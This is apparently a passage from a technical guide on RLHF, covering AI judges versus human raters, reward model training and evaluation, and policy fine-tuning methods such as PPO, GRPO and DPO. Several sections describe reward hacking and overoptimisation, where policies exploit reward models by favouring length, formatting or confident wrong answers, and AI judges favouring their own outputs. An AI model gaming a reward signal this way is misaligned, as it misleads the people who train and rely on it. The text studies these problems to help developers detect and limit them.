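Published figures for agreement between AI judges and people vary so much that a single average is of little use. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that compared AI judges' scores with medical experts' scores. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and clinical texts judged on several qualities at once.

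AI judges tend to do better with narrow questions. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had judges and experts assess whether answers met rubric criteria. Two of the three AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (average F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect). In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI judges given a detailed scheme agreed substantially with the clinically trained annotators and identified endorsements that ordinary raters missed.

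Broad comparisons are harder. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Three of the systems also judged the same pairs. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but ranked the others in a different order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5 across five qualities. With only four systems to rank, reversing the order of one pair changes tau by 1/3, so the differences between judges are less certain than their overall disagreement with the physicians.

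Combining the three judges gave a tau of −0.07, worse than two of the judges did individually. As with human raters, voting can't remove a preference that the judges share. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) combined judges for rubric training by giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. This method beat every individual judge on a medical and a science test, while a plain average of the judges' scores didn't beat the best one.

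### A taste for their own style

GPT-5.5's agreement with the physicians was low partly because it rated its own answers highly, while the physicians ranked them last on all five qualities. The answers weren't identified as its own, but they were the shorter ones in 83% of comparisons, so it may have favored short answers more than the physicians did.

Other measurements also suggest that judges respond to a familiar style. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how each judge ranked its own medical answers with how other judges ranked them. Judges favoured their own answers, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models judge sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. With no names shown, the judges' preference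 for their own choices disappeared. Labelling a set as the judge's own work raised its score, even when the label was false.

AI judges don't always favour models from their own family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how much three judges favoured smaller models from their own family, compared with other judges. Two favoured them slightly more, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, and the third favoured them 2.8 points less. A developer should still hide model names from the judge, since doing so is easy, but choosing a judge from a different family than the policy probably matters more. The developer can then test that judge on pairs where people preferred the answer in the less familiar style.

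### Mixing human and AI labels

AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 25,000 AI labels cost $29 and 530 human labels cost $44, or about 0.1 cents and 8 cents per label. Three of four classifiers trained on the AI labels did better than those trained on a $316 set of human labels. Preference pairs take longer to read than short comments, and the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study typically took about two minutes per comparison. The price gap is therefore probably wider for expert work, though a strong judge that reasons at length also costs more.

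Many pipelines therefore let a model label every pair and send a few to people. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI judge labels all the pairs, a reward model trains on those labels, and people correct the labels that disagree most with the reward model's scores. The corrected data then trains the next reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, use the same idea to reduce the compute needed for judging. During training, a reward model that needs little compute scores most answers, and an AI judge that needs much more scores those for which the reward model's uncertainty is high.

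Sending uncertain pairs to people works best when the judge's mistakes are scattered. If a judge always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, and the wrong labels will seem to fit well. In the hate-speech study, classifiers trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with over 90% confidence. For classifiers trained on AI labels, the share was 11–30% with one labelling model and 21–39% with the other, so a check of uncertain cases would miss more of their errors. A developer should also send people a random sample of pairs, including ones on which every model agrees. About 500 pairs are enough to estimate the judge's rate of agreement with people to within roughly four percentage points.

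*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to guide the AI judges as well as to check them. People verify a small set of pairs under strict rules, using search engines and other tools. The system then tests a reward model trained on AI labels against these pairs. For each pair the model gets wrong, the system finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs and has a group of AI judges label them, showing the judges similar pairs that people have already labelled. After eight rounds, a second stage filters and labels millions more pairs without people.

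The resulting dataset had 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on it averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers' tests with parts of the method removed indicate that the human labels and the guided judging both contributed to the gain, so it didn't come from the dataset's size alone.

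### Choosing between the three

| | Hired raters | Users | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Two answers, the guidelines and any facts they look up | Their own purpose, and sometimes whether the answer worked | The text, and as many written criteria as the developer supplies |
| What they miss | What the user meant, and errors that take too long to check | Pleasant faults, and errors they have no means of checking | Unstated wishes, and faults the judge couldn't have fixed itself |
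| Typical bias | Length, confidence and agreement | Flattery, cheerful endings and dislike of refusals | A familiar style, and claims to have met the criteria |
| Cost | Highest, especially for experts | Little money, but real people meet the faults first | Lowest per label, and higher for strong judges |

For most chat products, it makes sense to have AI judges do most of the labelling against specific criteria, and to keep human raters for test sets, disputed pairs and random checks. Users' reactions are safer for finding problems than for setting the reward. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so if one kind of prompt suddenly gets many of them, it is worth sending those conversations to raters to find the fault.

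## Training the reward model

Reward model training fits the Bradley–Terry model to the preference pairs. Under this model, P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), and the loss for one pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater picked A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater picked B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to score differences.

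Training on a pair moves its two scores apart or together. The strength of this push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 0.69 if the rater picked B. A label to which the model gave a low probability therefore has more effect, even if the label is mistaken. Once the gap between the scores reaches 4, the strength is only 0.02 for a label that agrees with the scores and 0.98 for one that disagrees.

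The gap between the two answers' rewards stops changing when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who pick each answer. The gap is about 2.2 if 90% of raters would pick A, and about 0.4 if 60% would. It therefore measures how consistently people choose an answer, which can differ from how much better the answer is. If 98% of raters prefer a version without a spelling mistake, the mistake lowers the reward by almost 4 points. If so many raters miss a dangerous error in a medical answer that only 60% pick the correct version, the error lowers it by about 0.4.

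### Comparing scores between prompts

Training doesn't set the overall level of a prompt's scores, so comparing raw scores between prompts can mislead. CharacterFlywheel ran into this problem when it used low average scores to find difficult prompts. Nie and colleagues' fixed threshold for selecting fine-tuning replies has the same weakness. Long conversations tend to get lower scores, so the threshold will probably reject more of their replies, including good ones.

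The average scores of two policies are comparable if both answer the same prompts, because any offset in the reward model's scores for a prompt affects both equally. But an average of 1.1 on coding prompts and 0.7 on poems doesn't show that a policy is better at coding than at poetry. To compare the two subjects, a developer can subtract the score of a reference answer to each prompt, then check how far above or below the reference the policy scores in each subject.

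### Starting weights, size and passes over the data

A developer usually starts with a trained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next token with one that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters and says that larger reward models generally cope better with new data.

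*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models from several starting models and scored them on a new benchmark, where random guessing would score about 25. The best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and the best built on the 70B version scored 76.1. In mathematics, which starting model was used mattered more than its size. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is itself strong at mathematics, beat the 70B ones.

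They also challenged the custom of training for only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. They trained eight of their eighteen best reward models for two passes. A developer can therefore try a second pass, but should check the result on pairs whose prompts were not in the training data.

The best starting weights also depend on the policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open supervised fine-tuned model. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often gave poor results, even when they had high benchmark scores and even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the policy's. Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own starting model rather than downloading the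 finished reward model.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

A pointwise reward model scores one completion at a time, while a pairwise model takes two together and predicts which is better. Nie and colleagues built both from Llama 3.1 70B. In their experiment on repeat labels, the pairwise model trained on one random label per pair was right on 72.5% of the pairs with unanimous labels, compared with 71.0% for the pointwise model. Processing both completions at once probably makes small differences easier to detect.

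The pairwise model is awkward to use in reinforcement learning. Scoring eight completions takes eight runs of a pointwise model, but comparing every pair takes 28 runs of a pairwise one. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which leaves no clear ranking to train on. Nie and colleagues therefore train the policy on pointwise scores and use both models to test it. The pairwise model may expose a policy that has learned to exploit the pointwise one, but the two models share starting weights and labels, so they may have some of the same faults.

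A pairwise model can also learn to favour whichever reply comes first. Nie and colleagues place the better reply in a random position during training to prevent this. A simple test is to swap the replies and count how often the model's preferred reply changes.

### Writing out reasons before a verdict

*RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write their judgement as text. A generative model can check a calculation or compare claims before it reaches a verdict, but it must write many tokens for each judgement. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) describes a hybrid in which one model writes an analysis and a second turns it into a score.

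Reasoning had little effect on accuracy in *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested reasoning and non-reasoning versions of four models on three benchmarks. The two versions of each model differed by at most 2.5 percentage points, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 was slightly less accurate on all three benchmarks.

The written reasons can also be wrong when the verdict is right. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says they froze during a presentation, and the reward model compares a sympathetic answer with a clinical one. It correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but the reason it generates is that the answer's bulleted list is easier to scan.

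Lai and colleagues measured how often models give poor reasons for correct verdicts by having Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the reasons missed the point in 59% of correct verdicts from RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning reward model, and 40% of those from Qwen3-14B, a general model. Training Qwen3-14B to get more verdicts right raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of poor reasons to 47%. When it was rewarded only if both the verdict and the reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of poor reasons fell to 29%.

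Gemini also wrote or compiled the reference explanations, so the measure partly captures how closely a model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. A model's stated reason may differ from what produced its verdict. The method is still useful for finding suspicious judgements for a person to read.

### Separate models for helpfulness and safety

Labels for helpfulness and safety can conflict. If a user asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous, raters judging helpfulness may prefer a direct answer and raters judging safety a cautious one. A single reward model trained on both sets of labels learns a compromise that depends on how many labels each set contains.

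With separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, a developer can set the balance explicitly and change it later without retraining them. But weights such as Han and colleagues' 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety have their intended effect only if the two sets of scores have a similar spread. If completions typically differ by 2 points on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, the weighted differences are 1.4 and 0.15, so safety has about a ninth of the influence of helpfulness.

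Some safety rules shouldn't be open to trade-offs. A developer might want to reject any completion below a certain safety score, but a Bradley–Terry score has no fixed level to use as a cutoff. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, such as whether a completion breaks a particular rule, works better for this because it outputs an estimated probability.

Separate models aren't always necessary. Malik and colleagues used two public collections of preference data. One was better for teaching safety and the other for factual accuracy. For every starting model they tried, training on both collections gave a higher average score than training on either alone.

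### What the model can learn in place of quality

Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the training pairs. A reward model that scored answers only by length could be right 70% of the time, close to the 72% that InstructGPT's reward model achieved. Scoring the longer answer 0.85 higher would reduce the average loss from 0.69, the loss for guessing, to 0.61. The loss does not distinguish this improvement from one that comes from judging the content.

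Format and tone can work in the same way. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if winning answers are often detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. Accuracy can hide this. In the presentation example, the sympathetic answer was also the one with bullets, so a model that rewarded bullets would rank the pair correctly.

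Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so a Bradley–Terry reward model can't lower its loss by giving every answer about romance a higher score, as a user-signal model trained on single replies can. Topic can still become a shortcut when one completion changes the subject or when a habit improves answers only in certain subjects. For example, the model may learn from coding prompts that headings are good and then reward them in condolence letters.

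A developer can test for shortcuts with pairs of completions that differ in one feature. To test formatting, the developer adds bullets and bold type to a set of plain answers without changing the words, then measures the average change in score. For a second set of pairs, the developer keeps the format the same and changes one true statement to a false one. If formatting adds 0.6, the false statement subtracts 0.3, and the two effects are additive, a false answer with bullets and bold type will score 0.3 higher on average than a true one without them.

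How the score should change depends on the feature being edited. Adding a sentence that repeats an earlier one should lower it slightly, while adding a useful example may justify a higher score. If a language model makes the edits, it may change more than the chosen feature, so a person should read a sample of them. Paraphrases that should leave the score unchanged are also useful, since they show how much it varies with wording alone.

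*Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes RM-Bench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model's scores reflect small changes in content and stay stable when the style changes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes another, Long-form RewardBench, which tests long answers and checks whether scores depend on their length or on where an error occurs.

### Accuracy and RewardBench 2

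The usual test of a reward model is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the completion the rater chose. Disagreement among raters limits this accuracy, and the test completions are usually older than those the model will score during reinforcement learning.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the source of the completions matters. A reward model trained on answers from UltraFeedback picked the better answer in 76.2% of other pairs from that dataset, but in only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy the researchers planned to train.

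RewardBench 2 is a harder public test. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unreleased conversations with real users. The prompts cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. Outside the ties section, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. A model that got each comparison right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would rank the correct answer first only 73% of the time.

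The ties section covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with only small differences among the correct answers. If "red" scored much higher than the other correct colors, reinforcement learning could teach the policy to say "red" every time.

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict how well they perform in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers to each prompt, using prompts from seven public tests. Their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

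In reinforcement learning, a reward model's benchmark score was much less closely related to the quality of the resulting policy. Low scores did identify some poor reward models. But among reward models that matched the policy's starting model and prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies, all about as good as one trained directly on the same preference data. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so their results may not show that a policy would soon have learned to exploit some of the reward models.

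*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among leading reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse policies. Public benchmarks are therefore reasonable for rejecting weak candidates but poor for choosing among strong ones for reinforcement learning.

### Why training can be slow with an accurate reward model

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. It raises the probability of a completion according to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. If three equally likely completions score −1, 0.5 and 2, the best one is 1.5 above the average. If they score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order is the same, but the best one is only 0.01 above the average, and its probability barely changes.

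Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the scores among responses to the same prompt. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result holds even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

They tested the theory on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a gold reward model in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and UltraFeedback answers. A sixth ranked completions in the same order as the gold model but with smaller gaps between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale, so the variances below reflect how far apart each model scores this policy's completions.

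| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's completions | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy completions | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy completions | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
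| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with a perfect ranking but compressed gaps improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training the policy on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training it on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

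After one pass, the variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's completions correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures cover only six reward models, and the artificial one with the perfect ranking helps make accuracy look useless. Razin and colleagues caution that accuracy isn't always a bad predictor.

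A wide spread in a reward model's scores is harmful if the scores are wrong. Among four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B gave the widest spread for every policy. Policies trained on it made the largest gains on its own scores, but the gains didn't carry over to the gold reward. The best reward model also varied by policy, so a developer should measure both spread and accuracy on the policy to be trained.

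### Newer ways to predict usefulness

Some errors in a reward model do little damage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a completion with a below-average score usually loses probability, so its exact score matters little. Suppose the policy's average score on a prompt is 1.0, and the reward model gives a good completion 0.3 and a bad one 0.6. The ranking is wrong, but training will still tend to make the bad completion less likely.

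An error in the reward can even help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true rewards concentrated on it and stalled. Scoring the mediocre answer at −1 instead let the policy move straight to the best one. The proof covers only a simplified policy with a single prompt, so it suggests what can happen in a language model but doesn't justify adding errors deliberately.

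"Harm-aware" accuracy, which is based on this theory, counts a wrong ranking as an error only if the bad completion also scores above the policy's average. In experiments that trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4. A reward model can also get perfect harm-aware accuracy while giving the good completions the lowest scores, as long as every bad completion in the test scores below the policy's average.

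Lai and colleagues report that the share of a reward model's verdicts with both the right answer and sound reasons predicts the policy's final performance much better than accuracy does. Across all their reward models, that share had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with final performance, while accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. For example, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

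Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still looks better, but six models are too few to be sure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) instead tests whether reward models follow individual users' criteria, and reports a closer match with trained policies than other benchmarks.

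None of these measures is reliable enough to replace a trial. A developer with two or three good candidate reward models can briefly train a small policy with each and have people compare the results. The small policy should come from the same model family as the real one, because the best reward model can depend on the policy.

### What the remedies gain

The studies measure different things, so the gains below can't be ranked by size.

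| Remedy | Comparison | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| More data, with better checks | First and second versions of Skywork's 8B reward model | RewardBench 2 score rose from 73.1 to 84.1 |
| A larger model | Malik and colleagues' best 8B and 70B Llama models | RewardBench 2 score rose from 72.8 to 76.1 |
| Labels on the policy's own completions | Razin and colleagues' mixtures with 0% and 75% | Accuracy on the policy's completions rose from 58.7% to 65.6% |
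| Checking the reasons as well as the verdict | Lai and colleagues' 14B reward models | Policy's average test score rose from 59.4 to 61.7 |

The first Skywork version used only about 80,000 pairs, so the gain reflects both the second version's larger dataset and its human-guided labelling. The second version's 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.7, slightly above the first version's 8-billion-parameter model. For a team that can make only one improvement, better data looks like a stronger choice than a larger model. Some of the data budget is worth spending on labels for the policy's own completions, because a public benchmark can't show how well the reward model judges them.

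Noise-aware losses are meant to limit the damage from wrong labels. Pan and colleagues, who estimated the noise in HH-RLHF, compare each label with the model's predictions for texts of similar meaning and leave out the examples that fit worst. The developer chooses what share of examples to keep, and the best share was close to the share of correct labels.

With artificially flipped labels, the method reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's squared error on safety ratings from 0.087 to 0.066. A 72-billion-parameter model with the ordinary loss reached only 0.078. Trained policies benefited less. On three safety tests scored from 0 to 1, a Qwen policy gained 0.02 to 0.05, and a Llama policy gained 0.01 to 0.04.

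Real labels are harder to clean. A developer seldom knows the share of wrong labels, as the conflicting estimates for HH-RLHF show. The method also assumes that wrong labels stand out among similar examples, which isn't true when raters share a bias. If most labels favour flattery, the method may drop the few that favour a blunt, honest answer.

Ensembles address random differences between reward models. A developer trains several models on the same data, with different starting seeds or different samples of pairs, and combines their scores. If each model's error has variance s² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error for k models is

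s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging the scores of five reward models whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 reduces the error variance by 32%. Adding more models could never reduce it by more than 40%, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share. Models trained on the same labels tend to share a bias toward length or flattery, so an ensemble can't be expected to remove that bias.

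A developer can use the lowest score in the ensemble instead of the average. Suppose three models give one completion 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and another −0.8, 0.6 and 2.3. The second completion has the higher average (0.7 against 0.5), but using the lowest score favours the first, on which the models agree. Each model's scores must first be centred within the prompt, or the model with the lowest overall level would always determine the result. Razin and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, another possible benefit of ensembles, which is that several reward models are less likely than one to give all of a policy's completions nearly the same score. Running five models costs about five times as much as running one, so an ensemble should be compared with a single larger model or with more labels for the same money.

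## Fine-tuning the policy against the reward model

Fine-tuning shifts the policy towards completions that the reward model scores highly. The hard part is knowing how far to shift it, because the scores become less reliable as the policy's completions become less like those the reward model was trained on.

### What β does

The usual objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is normally the starting model. For a fixed reward model, this objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

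new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. If one completion scores one point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 1.4 when β is 3 and 7.4 when β is 0.5.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The policy starts with a 69% probability of giving a plain answer, which has a true value of 0 and a reward model score of 0. It has a 30% probability of giving a good answer, whose true value and score are both 1. The remaining 1% is for a confident, neatly formatted, wrong answer, which has a true value of −1 but a score of 3.

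| β | Plain | Good | Wrong | Mean score | Mean true value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no change) | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 2% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 40% | 48% | 12% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 32% | 58% | 2.06 | −0.26 | 2.19 |

At first, most of the shifted probability goes to the good answer, because it was already common. The wrong answer's probability grows by a larger factor but starts near zero. The true value peaks at about 0.38 when β is near 1.3, then falls as the wrong answer comes to dominate. This is a small example of overoptimisation. The mean score rises all the way down the table, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the worst row.

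A real prompt has too many possible completions to list, so nobody can compute Z(x) exactly. The methods below get the policy to favour high-scoring completions without computing Z(x).

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n completions from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, leaving the policy unchanged. The KL divergence of the chosen completions' distribution from the policy's is about log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 0.6 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

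In the three-answer example, the mean true value is 0.69 for best-of-4 and 0.70 for best-of-16. It falls to −0.27 for best-of-100, because the wrong answer appears in 63% of sets of 100 and is chosen whenever it does. Best-of-4 has nearly the same mean score as β = 1 (0.85 against 0.83) but almost twice the true value. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so scoring the wrong answer 30 instead of 3 would not change which answer it picks.

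The drawback is that the policy must generate n completions for every user request. Rejection sampling generates them during training instead, and fine-tunes the policy on the winners. In CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues choose the most suitable model from a pool for each prompt. They rebuild the set of winning completions from recent traffic for every new version. The pool includes 405-billion-parameter models that Meta trains in the same way but doesn't release, because the 70-billion-parameter ones are cheaper to run. The smaller model can therefore learn from a larger model's replies.

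### PPO and GRPO

Reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at a time and samples new completions as it goes. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert reduces the whole family of algorithms to multiplying the direction that makes a completion more likely by a number for how good the completion was. The update makes the completion more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

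Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, works like this:

1. The policy writes a completion, and the reward model scores it.
2. The reference model computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the KL charge for a token as β times the log of the policy's probability minus the log of the reference model's. If the policy gave a word a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.3, the charge is 0.07 with β at 0.1. The reward model's score usually arrives only at the last token.
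3. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the amount by which the outcome beat this estimate.
4. The policy raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one update.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes clipping, which keeps the policy close to its own recent version, from the KL penalty, which keeps it close to the reference model. Even with clipping, many small updates can move the policy far from where it started.

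The value model is another large language model that has to be trained alongside the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. The policy writes several completions to each prompt, and each completion's advantage is

(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The four moon-landing completions that scored −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 in the earlier example would get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. The four roleplay completions, which scored −2.1, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9, would get about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.2 push the policy about as hard as a gap of 2.4. This helps if the reward model ranks completions well but gives them similar scores. If the 0.2 gap is noise, the policy is trained on it as strongly as on a real difference in quality.

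A developer can leave out prompts whose scores barely differ, or skip the division. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) skips the division in its experiments.

### DPO

DPO starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the score:

r(x, y) = β × log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + β × log Z(x)

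The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the Z(x) term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would go. For a preferred completion w and a rejected completion l, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

where π is the policy's probability and π₀ the reference model's. Training needs the labelled pairs and these two models. For each pair, the developer computes four probabilities and updates the policy, without sampling anything new.

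With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred completion's probability and halving the rejected one's gives a predicted preference of only 53%. To predict 90%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion, or about 12% per token over 200 tokens. The loss depends only on this ratio, so it can fall while the preferred completion becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

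| Method | Models it needs | New completions | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Policy, reward model | n for every user request | Nothing, since the policy stays the same |
| Rejection sampling | Policy, reward model | Several per training prompt | The best completion |
| PPO | Policy, reward model, reference model, value model | Throughout training | Each score, compared with the value model's estimate |
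| GRPO | Policy, reward model and usually a reference model | Several per prompt, throughout training | Each score, compared with the group's average |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | None | Which completion won |

Developers often combine these methods. Nie and colleagues use DPO as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, then run reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, they initially used online DPO, which applies the DPO loss to completions the policy has just generated, and later switched to GRPO.

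Nie and colleagues compared the two in a live test, starting from the same checkpoint and using the same data. The GRPO model's engagement breadth was 1.52% higher. They think it did better because GRPO uses the scores of all the completions rather than one winner and one loser. They report no margin of error and no result for depth. The test was limited to one product and did not cover ordinary DPO on a fixed set of pairs. They add that other design choices can matter more than the exact loss. For example, using newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%.

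### The 2022 curves

The classic measurements of overoptimisation come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring quality throughout many training runs would have taken too many human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

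They described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

- best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b), so halving b doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then fit the data from a test with n up to 60,000.

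Larger reward models had a smaller b. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy improved less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

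Gao and colleagues distinguished two causes of disappointing results. Suppose a score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in the score is real. The policy improves less than its score does, but it never gets worse. Quality falls only if the reward model has a different kind of error. For example, it may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues thought errors of this kind mainly caused the falling part of the curves.

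Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a limit of, say, 10 nats means something different for each method. The experiments also leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want, because they used the gold model's scores as the ground truth.

Later work found the same pattern in other settings. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy using PPO with a very small β of 0.0001. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and ended up negative. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits the GPT-4-judged win rates of DPO-style methods. Correcting for length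 changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't stop the overoptimisation.

### How far a set of labels can take a policy

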